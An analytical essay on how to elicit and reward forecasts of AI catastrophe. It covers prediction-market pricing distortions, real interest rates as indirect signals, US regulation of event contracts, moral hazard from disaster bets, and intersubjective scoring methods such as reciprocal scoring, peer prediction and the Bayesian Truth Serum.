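Wealth is also very uneven. New users start with 1,000 mana, while one commenter on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* mentioned a balance of 2 million. The owner of an account that size could hold an extinction market's price at almost any level. Manifold lets users place a standing order to buy at a chosen price, and at 14% every 14 mana bet on "yes" matches 86 mana bet on "no". A "yes" order for 100,000 mana, a twentieth of that balance, would therefore keep the price from falling below 14% until others had bet about 614,000 mana on "no". There is no evidence that anyone has done this to Dillard's market.

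Many people also bet for fun. When Manifold launched the new loans, its chief executive wrote that borrowing on demand is fun and a slow daily trickle of mana is boring, though he also listed accuracy among his goals. One heavy trader complained that the changes made a relaxing hobby feel like an unpaid job. Another cared little about owning more mana but used the balance to track how well they were predicting. A play-money market needs traders with that attitude, but on an extinction market, even that trader's balance will show only whether other people's opinions moved in the direction the trader bet.

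## Real-money markets

Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet real money on future events. By 2026 the two sites were handling billions of dollars of trades a month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). If the price on next month's election is wrong, anyone who notices can profit within weeks. Traders have much less incentive to correct a wrong price on a catastrophe in 2050, even if they are sure to survive and collect, because the payout is decades away.

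### The break-even price

A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens. A risk-neutral trader who believes the event has probability *p* and buys a share for *x* dollars gains 1 − *x* if it happens and loses *x* if it doesn't. A dollar after the catastrophe is worth λ times as much to her as a dollar without one. Assume for now that the money in the bet earns the market rate of return, so that waiting costs her nothing. She breaks even when

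λ*p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*x*, which gives *x* = λ*p* / (λ*p* + 1 − *p*).

This is also her best report under a proper scoring rule, so replacing points with dollars doesn't remove the bias. If she believes 2% and her λ is 0.1, she will pay at most 0.2 cents for "yes" and will buy "no" whenever "yes" trades higher. If the event is extinction, she will pay nothing for "yes".

Real money can also push λ above 1. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay from the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, suggests that catastrophe insurance at about 5 cents on the dollar would give groups like Sentinel more to spend in an emergency. The essay doesn't quantify that need, but a relief organisation that valued a dollar three times as much after a disaster, and put the probability of one at 2%, would pay up to 5.8 cents per dollar of payout.

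The value of λ also depends on whether anyone can settle the contract. At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether the event has happened, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. At Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their UMA. After a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, a winner could be paid only if the staff member or voters were still able to decide, the news reports they rely on were still being published, and the payment system still worked.

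### The cost of locked-up money

Now suppose the money in the bet earns nothing. December 2026 to the end of 2050 is 24 years, and at 4% interest, compounded continuously, a dollar due at the end of that period is worth 38.3 cents today. If the probability of the event is 2% and both kinds of share pay at the deadline, a "no" share is worth at most 37.5 cents and a "yes" share about 0.8 cents, even with λ at 1. A trader who plans to hold to the end will buy "no" only if "yes" costs more than about 62 cents, and will buy "yes" only if it costs less than 1 cent. At any price in between, she has no reason to correct the market.

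If a "yes" share paid out as soon as the event happened, and the risk were spread evenly over the 24 years, it would be worth about 1.3 cents. A "yes" share on extinction would be worth nothing, and the gap would run from zero to about 62 cents.

Strong disagreement between traders doesn't solve the problem, because together they must put up the whole dollar that the winner will collect. A trader certain of the catastrophe, and of being paid, would offer at most 38.3 cents for "yes", and one certain it wouldn't happen would offer at most 38.3 cents for "no". That totals 76.6 cents, less than the dollar needed. At 4% interest, no two people can both expect to profit from holding such a contract to a deadline more than about 17 years away. Anyone who trades it must be hoping to resell it or want something other than the final payment.

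The distortion is smaller over short periods, but it still affects the prices of rare events. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening within a year, a "no" share is worth 96 cents, so the "yes" price could stay near 4 cents. A reader who took that price as traders' estimate of the risk would get 4%, forty times the true probability.

An ordinary long shot shows the same problem. According to the dataset *kalshi scraper*, at the end of June 2026 Kalshi traders could buy "no" for 94 cents on whether Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, would be the next secretary general of NATO. A trader who knew she would not get the job could make 6 cents. If NATO took two years to change its secretary general, that would be a return of about 3% a year, less than government bonds paid. The price therefore doesn't show that anybody thought she had a 6% chance.

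### Interest and resale

A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on open bets. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes a Polymarket contract that paid 4% a year on bets about whether J. D. Vance would win the 2028 presidential election. If the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere, the price again follows the break-even formula.

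The interest paid on a bet has to closely match what the trader could earn elsewhere, though. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* puts the yield on 30-year US government bonds at 5.17% in the summer of 2026. A trader who earned 4% on a bet for 24 years when she could have earned 5.17% elsewhere would pay at most 74 cents for "no" on an event with a 2% probability, so a "yes" price of 26 cents could persist. She would also have to trust the platform to survive and keep paying interest for that long. On a question about extinction, interest that fully matched returns elsewhere would push the "yes" price to zero whatever the risk, just as an immediate loan of the whole stake would on Manifold.

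Traders can also resell before the deadline, as they do on Manifold, but each needs a buyer who will wait for the deadline or find another buyer. The table shows the range of "yes" prices at which traders who hold to the end would neither buy nor sell, if the probability were 2% at each date.

| Years to the deadline | Most a "no" share is worth | "Yes" prices that nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|
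| 24 | 37.5 cents | 0.8 to 62.5 cents |
| 10 | 65.7 cents | 1.3 to 34.3 cents |
| 5 | 80.2 cents | 1.6 to 19.8 cents |
| 1 | 94.2 cents | 1.9 to 5.8 cents |

As the deadline approaches, the top of the range falls and the value of "no" in the table rises, but only by 4% a year, which is what someone who buys "no" early could have earned elsewhere. She earns more only if other traders change their minds sooner. Resale works well for a contract with news every week, since traders can then act on evidence long before the deadline.

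### What traders can bet on

As of early December 2026, neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to offer a contract on human extinction or on AI killing a given number of people. Their AI contracts are mostly about companies and products. Kalshi's science listings from February 2026, copied on Longterm Wiki, included markets on benchmark scores and on which company would have the best coding model at the end of the year. Polymarket had a market titled *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*

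The contracts closest to AI risk are on pauses in AI development. Kalshi settles one using announcements from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and reporting by *The New York Times*, according to its contract terms, *AIPAUSE*. Polymarket had a similar contract about Anthropic alone, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

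| Event | Site | Price of "yes" | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October | Polymarket | 40% | 10 October 2026 |
| Anthropic is worth $1.5–1.75 trillion at its public offering | Polymarket | 65.5% | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic has the best coding model at the end of 2026 | Kalshi | 44% | February 2026 |

Traders had bought and sold $319,365 of shares across all the possible valuations. That is small compared with billions of dollars a month, even though the question was about money and would resolve by the end of 2027.

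The price of a bet that a company will pause AI training is hard to convert into a probability of catastrophe. The company might pause because it found something dangerous, because a government told it to, or to show rivals that it was willing to. Traders who expect a pause may even think it makes catastrophe less likely.

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes putting $1 million of liquidity, money that lets traders make large bets at stable prices, into each of 100 Polymarket questions about AI. At 4% interest, tying up $100 million would cost $4 million a year, and the essay suggests there are more efficient ways to spend that much on forecasting. The money could produce useful prices on things such as cyberattacks or job losses within the next year or two, even though nobody would survive to collect on a bet on extinction, a common objection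 that one reader raised.

### What American law allows

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these contracts in the United States. On 4 December 2026 it approved a rule called "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations" (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026).

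The CFTC can block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) explains that the agency has 90 days to decide, and that the contract may stay on the market if the agency issues no order. The CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The rule establishing the review process takes effect 60 days after official publication.

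Only some AI catastrophes clearly fall into these categories. A contract on terrorists using a chatbot to make a biological weapon would almost certainly fail review. One on an AI system escaping human control might not involve any of the five activities, although the CFTC can add similar ones. If the agency did review it, the contract would do poorly on the factors that EconoTimes lists, which include usefulness for hedging and price discovery, reliable settlement, and the risk of manipulation. Nobody could use a contract on extinction as a hedge or settle it as a "yes". A contract on an AI-caused power cut that cost $1 billion would be much easier to justify.

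Polymarket directs American traders to a separate site, so the CFTC's rule may not determine what it offers outside the United States. Traders in every country face the same problem of having their capital locked up until a market resolves.

### Interest rates as an indirect market

Some economists look for investors' beliefs about AI in the real interest rate, the return that lenders get after inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected transformative AI would push this rate up whether they expected it to go well or badly. In the good case, defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year, people expect to be far richer later, so they have less reason to save now. In the bad case, extinction, they have no reason to save for a future they won't see. In both cases people lend less, so borrowers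 have to offer higher rates.

Economists call this consumption smoothing. In a standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly probability of extinction,

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With θ at 1, an expected rise in growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the rate. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds 1 point.

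Money is worthless after extinction, so traders in a prediction market have no reason to buy "yes". In the bond market, the same fact gives people a reason to spend, which moves the interest rate. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows the difference formally. If two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on futures in which money still has some value. The price of a "yes" share relative to that of a bond with the same date is such a ratio, so it contains no information about extinction, although the bond's own price does.

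Chow and colleagues tested the theory's claim about growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found a similar relationship using 30 years of inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They acknowledge that the observations overlap. Neither test involves growth near 30%. For extinction, they have to rely on theory and on research linking people's risk of death to how much they save.

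They prefer interest rates to share prices because AI's effect on shares is ambiguous. Faster growth would increase companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing.

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly mistaken.

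Even if the theory is right, rates can reveal only large differences in beliefs about extinction. Spread evenly over their periods, some of the published estimates would add the following amounts to the yearly rate.

| Estimate of extinction | Addition to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (XPT superforecasters) | 0.005 points |
| 3% by 2100 (XPT experts) | 0.04 points |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.1 points |
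| 70% within three years (Williams, without regulation or a slowdown) | 40 points |

Investors as a group don't believe the last of these, or long-term lending would have collapsed. But the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters would be too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's changes in rates. It's also impossible to tell a small risk of extinction from slightly faster growth by looking at rates, because both raise them.

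### Can anyone profit by correcting the rate?

The strongest criticism is about incentives. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that an investor who expects transformative AI soon can't get rich by betting on it. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the view that prices reflect what investors know.) The bet ties up her money until she is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. She is better off spending more, and no single person can spend enough to move interest rates. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that no financial analyst will ever be paid to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%.

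Resale partly answers this criticism. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity rises by 1 percentage point, its price falls by about 26%. An investor who borrowed such bonds and sold them before others became worried could buy them back for less once yields rose, and spend the profit before any catastrophe. But she would be betting on other investors' future opinions, and if they never became worried, she would lose money every year until the catastrophe.

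Other economists question whether rates would rise at all. In Caleb Maresca's model with different kinds of household, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), automation raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, leaving the households that set the price of safe bonds with less to spend. In an earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise because people race to build up wealth before AI arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) counters that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly brought new goods, such as treatments for ageing, people might save more now to afford them.

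Recent evidence doesn't fit the simple theory well. Andrews and Farboodi studied US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the standard model, the falls imply that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by 0.098 points.

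Taken literally, that last figure is hard to believe. If all 30 changes had lasted, together they would have lowered the yearly probability by about 2.9 points, so investors' starting estimate would have had to be above 2.9%. It also seems odd that faster progress would make investors think both extinction and limitless wealth were less likely. Explanations based on who owns what, or on a safer government budget, seem more plausible, and if they are right, the fall in yields is weak evidence about catastrophe.

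Real interest rates have meanwhile risen. DoubleLine reported that the yield on 30-year inflation-linked bonds was back near 3% in the summer of 2026, its highest since the global financial crisis. Simpler causes can explain the rise, so it need not be the warning that the 2023 argument predicted. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real rates jumped sharply after the "Liberation Day" US tariff announcement and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to worries about inflation, but allows that investors may expect faster growth. It notes that the 10-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, during the dot-com boom.

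Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested whether AI news explains the rise in the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. Their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news, so the rise must have happened at other times. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Investors may learn about AI gradually instead of on release days, which this method would miss. For now, nobody can infer a probability of AI catastrophe from interest rates.

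### Would people cause disasters to win bets?

A contract that pays when something terrible happens gives its holder a reason to want that event, and perhaps to help cause it, a problem economists call moral hazard. The worry has some basis in existing markets. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words on which people had been betting, which he could do at no loss to himself. Defector's *Prediction Markets Are Betting On A Grim Future* says that traders had wagered $84,000 on what speakers would say.

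Causing a disaster costs much more, and the possible winnings are limited. A trader who holds *N* "yes" shares and can raise the probability of the event by *d* gains an expected λ × *N* × *d* dollars. At 4 cents each, 100,000 shares cost $4,000. An AI company employee who held that many and could raise the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point by weakening a safeguard would gain an expected $1,000, which is little reason to risk a career and a prison sentence. A criminal who held the same shares and could make the accident certain would make a profit of $96,000.

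No trader can win more than other people have bet against her. That sum is fairly small in today's AI contracts, but adding $1 million of liquidity to a question would increase the potential winnings from sabotage as well as from good forecasting. The motive for sabotage is strongest for disasters that leave banks and courts working, such as a power cut or a cyberattack. Contracts on extinction give nobody that motive, because λ is zero, but they would also be the least informative about risk.

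For every "yes" share there is a "no" share, whose holder has an equal financial interest in preventing the event. This is only partly reassuring, because one person can often cause an accident that many people would struggle to prevent.

Market operators can write contracts that no single person can easily influence. Roberts (2026) reported in *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with new JFK airport wager* that Kalshi returned to betting on cancelled flights in July 2026 with a contract about JFK airport in New York rather than specific flights. If the contract had covered a single flight, a passenger could have settled the bet by phoning in a bomb threat. Contracts on one person are harder to make safe. White, in *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president’s demise*, criticised Kalshi and Polymarket for markets on Donald Trump leaving office that could pay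 out if he died.

Trading on secrets is a more common problem than sabotage. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes it as rampant on Polymarket. Insider trading has some appeal for AI risk, since an engineer who knew that a company's new model was dangerous could reveal it through the price without speaking to a journalist. But the engineer would also profit from hiding the danger from colleagues and regulators until after placing the bet. Someone able to cause a large AI accident could also make far more by shorting the company's stock once it is publicly traded, so banning disaster contracts would remove only a small part of the incentive to cause one.

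## Scoring forecasters against one another

Traders who bet on extinction can never collect their winnings, and forecasters who won't be scored until 2100 have little reason to care about their scores. An organiser can avoid both problems by ignoring the outcome and paying people next week based on how their forecasts compare with other people's, which researchers call intersubjective scoring. The catastrophe-state value λ then no longer affects a forecaster's incentives, because she gets the same payment on the same day whether or not AI kills everyone in 2060. This removes her financial reason to report zero but gives her a financial reason to consider what other forecasters think.

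Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting her belief whatever anyone else reports, but under intersubjective scoring her best report depends on theirs. A designer can therefore offer only an equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody could earn more by changing her own report alone. Most of these schemes have several equilibria, and in some of them everyone lies. Lehmann's review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, therefore advises against such schemes wherever the organiser can check the truth.

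### Matching answers

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards two people if they give the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game that showed the same picture to two randomly paired players and rewarded them for typing the same label. The game produced labels for large numbers of images at low cost.

Rewarding forecasters for matching a partner's answer works well for eliciting common knowledge but badly for eliciting expertise. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Similarly, a forecaster who has seen alarming unpublished tests of an AI system does better to ignore them if her partner hasn't seen them. Exact matching also suits probabilities poorly, because two people who say 8% and 9% earn nothing even though they nearly agree.

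### Scoring against a crowd average

Proxy scoring replaces the partner with a combination of many forecasts, and pays for closeness instead of an exact match. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, developed a version of the Brier score that works this way. In the simplest case, a forecaster who reports *r* when the crowd average is *m* gets a penalty of (*r* − *m*)². Her expected penalty is

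(*r* − expected *m*)² + variance of *m*,

so she should report whatever she expects the crowd average to be. That is her own belief only if she has no reason to think the crowd will come out higher or lower than she does. If she believes 3% and expects the crowd to average 1%, she should report 1%.

A crowd average is much less noisy than an outcome. If the right probability is 3% and the crowd average matches it, an organiser who scores forecasters against that average (proxy scoring) needs one question instead of about 680 to tell a forecaster who says 3% from one who says 0.38%. But if the crowd average is 0.38%, the forecaster who says 0.38% gets the better score, even though 3% is right. Using data from a large geopolitical tournament where crowd forecasts were fairly accurate, Witkowski and colleagues found that proxy scoring could perform comparably to proper scoring when there were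 few questions.

Developers of language models also have to wait weeks or months to learn whether a model's forecasts were right. In *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) scored each model's forecasts against a combination of other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with Brier scores and predicted future performance almost as well as Brier scores did. How well the method worked depended heavily on how the forecasts were combined. Simple means and medians sometimes worked badly, while averaging the logarithms of the odds and then extremizing, which means moving the result further from 50%, worked consistently.

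For an improbable catastrophe, the method used to combine forecasts could determine the combined estimate. Suppose three language models give 1%, 3% and 20%. Their mean is 8% and their median is 3%. Averaging the log-odds gives 4.1%, and multiplying that average by 1.5 to extremize it gives 0.9%. Researchers can find the best multiplier for ordinary questions by looking at outcomes, but they can't do this for extinction. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they may well share mistakes.

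### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method in which an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into separate groups, and pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. Forecasters can share information within their group but not between groups. The method depends on everyone expecting the other group to work hard and be unbiased, so that the best way to predict its median is to forecast the event itself as accurately as possible.

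Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can guess zero with no effort, find 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million by careful modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match.

| What all three report | Effort | Does anyone gain by switching alone? |
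|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | No |
| 100 million | Medium | No |
| 500 million | High | No |

All three rows are equilibria. If the prize is worth $100 to each forecaster and the modelling costs each $30 in time, they are better off agreeing on zero than doing the modelling. For AI extinction, the quick search would turn up the published medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and forecasters could all win by copying the same one.

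To remove the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the careful work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody will, and that everyone who does it expects to reach the same answer. They conclude that only the high-effort equilibrium remains, but another remains too. If Bob and Charlie both report zero, nobody is paid, and neither can win by switching alone because all three answers have to match.

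One diligent forecaster helps even less when the organiser pays for closeness to a median. If ten members of an 11-person group report zero, the median is zero whatever the other member reports, and the opposing group should report zero too. The scheme depends on forecasters expecting most of the others to be diligent. Recruiting people with reputations to protect makes that expectation more reasonable. Karger and colleagues also suggest requiring visible contributions to group discussions and rewarding good written explanations.

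### Weighing truth against agreement

Karger and colleagues also model forecasters who care about both truth and the prize. Let *θ* be the correct forecast. A forecaster who puts in effort *e* receives a signal that is normally distributed around *θ* with variance 1/*e*, so more work brings her closer to the truth on average. If she reports *f* and the average report is *f̄*, her utility is

−*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*),

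where *α* is how much she cares about the truth, *π* is the strength of the reward for agreement and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. As the appendix to the 2022 report by Karger and colleagues shows, her best report is

*f* = [*α* / (*α* + *π*)] × her estimate of *θ* + [*π* / (*α* + *π*)] × her estimate of *f̄*.

If all the other forecasters in a large group report their signals honestly, their errors cancel and the average report equals *θ*, the true value. A forecaster's estimate of the average is then also her estimate of the truth, so she reports it.

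The prize also gives the forecaster a reason to put in more effort. Her expected loss is (*α* + *π*)/*e* + *C*(*e*), and if *C*(*e*) = *ce*, she minimises it by choosing *e* = √((*α* + *π*)/*c*). Raising *π* from zero to three times *α* doubles her effort and halves the variance of her signal, even though the organiser never learns *θ*.

### An error that everyone shares

These results depend on signals that centre on the truth. Suppose instead that all the forecasters rely on the same flawed research, so their signals centre on *θ* + *b*. If nobody notices, everyone still reports their own signal, the average is *θ* + *b*, and anybody who reported the truth would be paid less. The expected squared error of each report is *b*² + 1/*e*. A larger prize reduces 1/*e* but leaves *b*² unchanged, so the reports cluster more closely around the same wrong number.

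Suppose the best estimate of some AI risk is 10%, but flawed research leads most forecasters to estimate about 2%. One forecaster finds the flaw and expects the others to miss it. The estimate that maximises her expected score depends on how strongly the organiser rewards agreement with the other forecasters.

| Reward for agreement, relative to her concern for truth | Her report |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
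| Equal | 6% |
| Three times as strong | 4% |
| Nine times as strong | 2.8% |
| She cares only about the reward | 2% |

The error could persist even if every forecaster discovered it privately, because each might expect the others to keep repeating 2%. It disappears if they all know that everyone has noticed and all care at least a little about the truth. For example, if the reward for matching the others were three times as strong as that concern, each forecaster would keep only three quarters of the error she expected from the rest, so only zero error is stable. If they cared only about the money, any number could be an equilibrium.

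A shared error could make estimates too high as easily as too low. Reciprocal scoring pushes reports towards the other group's median, whether that is high or low, whereas rewards that lose their value after a catastrophe push them towards zero.

### Private information and collusion

A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language faces the same problem as a forecaster who finds the flaw. Karger and colleagues answer that private information is rare in large groups. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so she should use what she knows.

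That figure is sensitive to its assumptions. With 12 people in the other group, the chance that they all miss the article is 28%. With 50 people who each have a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 61%. The members' chances also aren't independent if the information is a confidential test result at an AI company, which the whole group will miss unless one of them works there. And whoever finds the article still has to persuade enough colleagues to move the median.

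Friends in opposite groups might also cheat. Two people can't shift the medians of large groups much, but one could tell the other her group's current median. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping membership anonymous, monitoring discussions and using more than two groups.

### Karger's two studies

In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Everyone received $5, and five people in each of three randomly assigned conditions could win $100. Karger and colleagues gave the prizes to the people whose predictions were closest to the actual outcomes in one condition, to those closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters in another, and to people chosen by lottery in the third. The table shows errors on a scale where zero is the average of the lottery condition and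 lower is better.

| Condition | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, whole range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People's best guesses were about as accurate under reciprocal scoring as under Brier scoring (*p* = 0.40), and clearly more accurate under both than under the lottery. On a secondary measure that also counted how well people stated their uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than Brier scoring (*p* = 0.03).

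The participants predicted the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, not one another's. Lehmann points out that people have a much stronger reason to look for the truth when they are trying to match known experts than when they are trying to match strangers from the same website. The instructions also told these participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, but told the lottery group to answer as if chatting with friends. Some of the improvement may have come from this difference in instructions.

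The forecasts suggest that people researched the questions instead of trying to guess the superforecasters' answers. For new cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000. People rewarded for matching them had a median of about 122,000, close to the medians under Brier scoring (118,000) and in the lottery condition (117,000).

For the second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues gave two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters two weeks to predict American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies, including mask mandates and school closures. The researchers had designed the method for questions like this, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government never adopted. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020.

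They also predicted total deaths without any new policy, with a pooled median of 110,212 for 2021. They gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths that year, but the United States had reported nearly 317,000 by 29 September. A participant who had foreseen this would have lost money by saying so. The close agreement on policies doesn't show that those estimates were right either. Both teams' forecasts favoured a three-week stay-at-home order over any other single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though they covered less strict versions.

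Afterwards, 7 of 19 survey respondents said they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven had at some point used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even where it might be wrong, and four had adjusted for a bias they expected in the other team. The theory predicts these distortions, though they were modest.

### Peer prediction

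One person's report can help predict another's even if the two see the world differently. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, uses this to score people's reports. The organiser assumes that everyone starts from the same known prior probability and then receives one noisy signal. He turns each person's report into a prediction of what someone else will report, and scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule.

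Suppose inspectors know that 20% of AI systems are dangerous. A dangerous system alarms an inspector 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an alarmed inspector should expect a 57% chance that a colleague is alarmed too, and a calm one should expect 14%. The organiser treats a report of alarm as a 57% forecast that a colleague will report alarm, and a report of calm as a 14% forecast, then uses the Brier score to compare the forecast with the colleague's actual report. If the colleague is honest, an alarmed inspector expects a penalty of 0.25 for telling the truth and 0.43 for lying.

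But the inspectors earn the most if both always report calm, because their penalty is then only 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 when both report honestly.

Alice Gao and colleagues (2014) tested this mechanism in an experiment, and participants learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. Lehmann notes that the design made cheating easy. Participants played many rounds, each round had only four possible results, and the researchers displayed the payment for each. A single round of forecasts about extinction would give people less chance to learn, though experienced forecasters might not need the practice.

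### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In a real survey, an organiser rarely knows what everyone believed beforehand. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, avoids the need for this knowledge by asking each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, as well as answers that prove more common than people predicted.

If respondents typically predict that 20% will call an AI catastrophe likely, and 30% do, everyone who said "likely" earns a bonus of ln(30/20), or 0.41, and everyone who said "unlikely" loses 0.13. Honesty can raise a respondent's score because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe is likely will expect that view to be more common than the average respondent predicts. The proof that this works requires a large group, a choice between fixed answers,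 and a shared prior from which everyone updates in the same way, but respondents often have very different priors.

Few people could work out such a score, so most experiments tell participants that they will earn more by answering honestly. In the charity study, this statement cut the share of earnings people said they would give from 77% to 47%, close to the 44% that others actually gave. That is evidence that the statement makes answers more honest, but not that the scoring rule does. The statement also isn't always true, since respondents can sometimes earn more by colluding.

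When Zhou and colleagues (2019) applied the rule to experts' long-range energy forecasts, the scores made little sense. According to Lehmann, an expert who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% would have earned a high score, and so would one who predicted at least 51%, but a prediction of 26–50% would have lost points.

Choice-matching, a simpler related method, pairs the unanswerable question with one that will resolve. For example, people might say whether they put the probability of extinction from AI above 5% and also forecast something about AI for next year. Each person's pay depends on her own score for next year's forecast and on the average score of those who gave the same answer about extinction. She should answer honestly if she thinks people who share her view will forecast best. Suitable pairs of questions can be hard to find. A survey in Warsaw tried to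 pair support for solar panels with support for planting trees, but only 54% of participants thought the two went together and 25% thought they were opposed.

### Markets that settle at their own price

A self-resolving market pays out each share at its closing price instead of waiting for the event. In the version by Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), each trade has a fixed probability of being the last, so nobody knows in advance which price will count. They proved that honest trading is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that a trader can gain little by trading dishonestly if everyone else is honest.

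Almost any price can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects a share to close at 14 cents, nobody profits by moving the price, whether the real probability is 1% or 50%. Traders on Manifold's extinction market who plan to sell before 2100 already face much the same problem.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) tested the idea by having people trade on the share of black balls in an urn, from which each person saw separate draws. Self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but many participants failed a check on whether they understood the rules, so they may not have known that their market was unusual. In an earlier experiment with 78 people by Christian Slamka and colleagues (2012), three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one. On yes-or-no questions, the self-resolving markets did no better than chance, so there was little information for any market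 design to reveal.

Aurélien Baillon and colleagues have better evidence that such bets make people work. In their peer betting, participants gain by backing an answer that proves more popular than its price implies. They asked people to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the right one. People could draw a marble from that box as a clue if they first did an unpaid task. Those betting on the answer itself did the most tasks, those betting on their peers did fewer, and those with no such reward did the fewest. People who gathered more clues also guessed better.

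### How good is the evidence?

The study closest to the problem of AI catastrophe is *Improving Low-Probability Judgments*, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2025). Lehmann reports that proxy scoring made forecasts of improbable events significantly more accurate than asking without a reward did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. The benefit therefore extends beyond forecasts of temperatures and oil prices. Atanasov and colleagues also elicited probabilities through long lists of binary choices, which took participants twice as long and made more of them drop out. The Bayesian Truth Serum and peer betting may run into the same problems, because they would need such lists to measure a small probability precisely.

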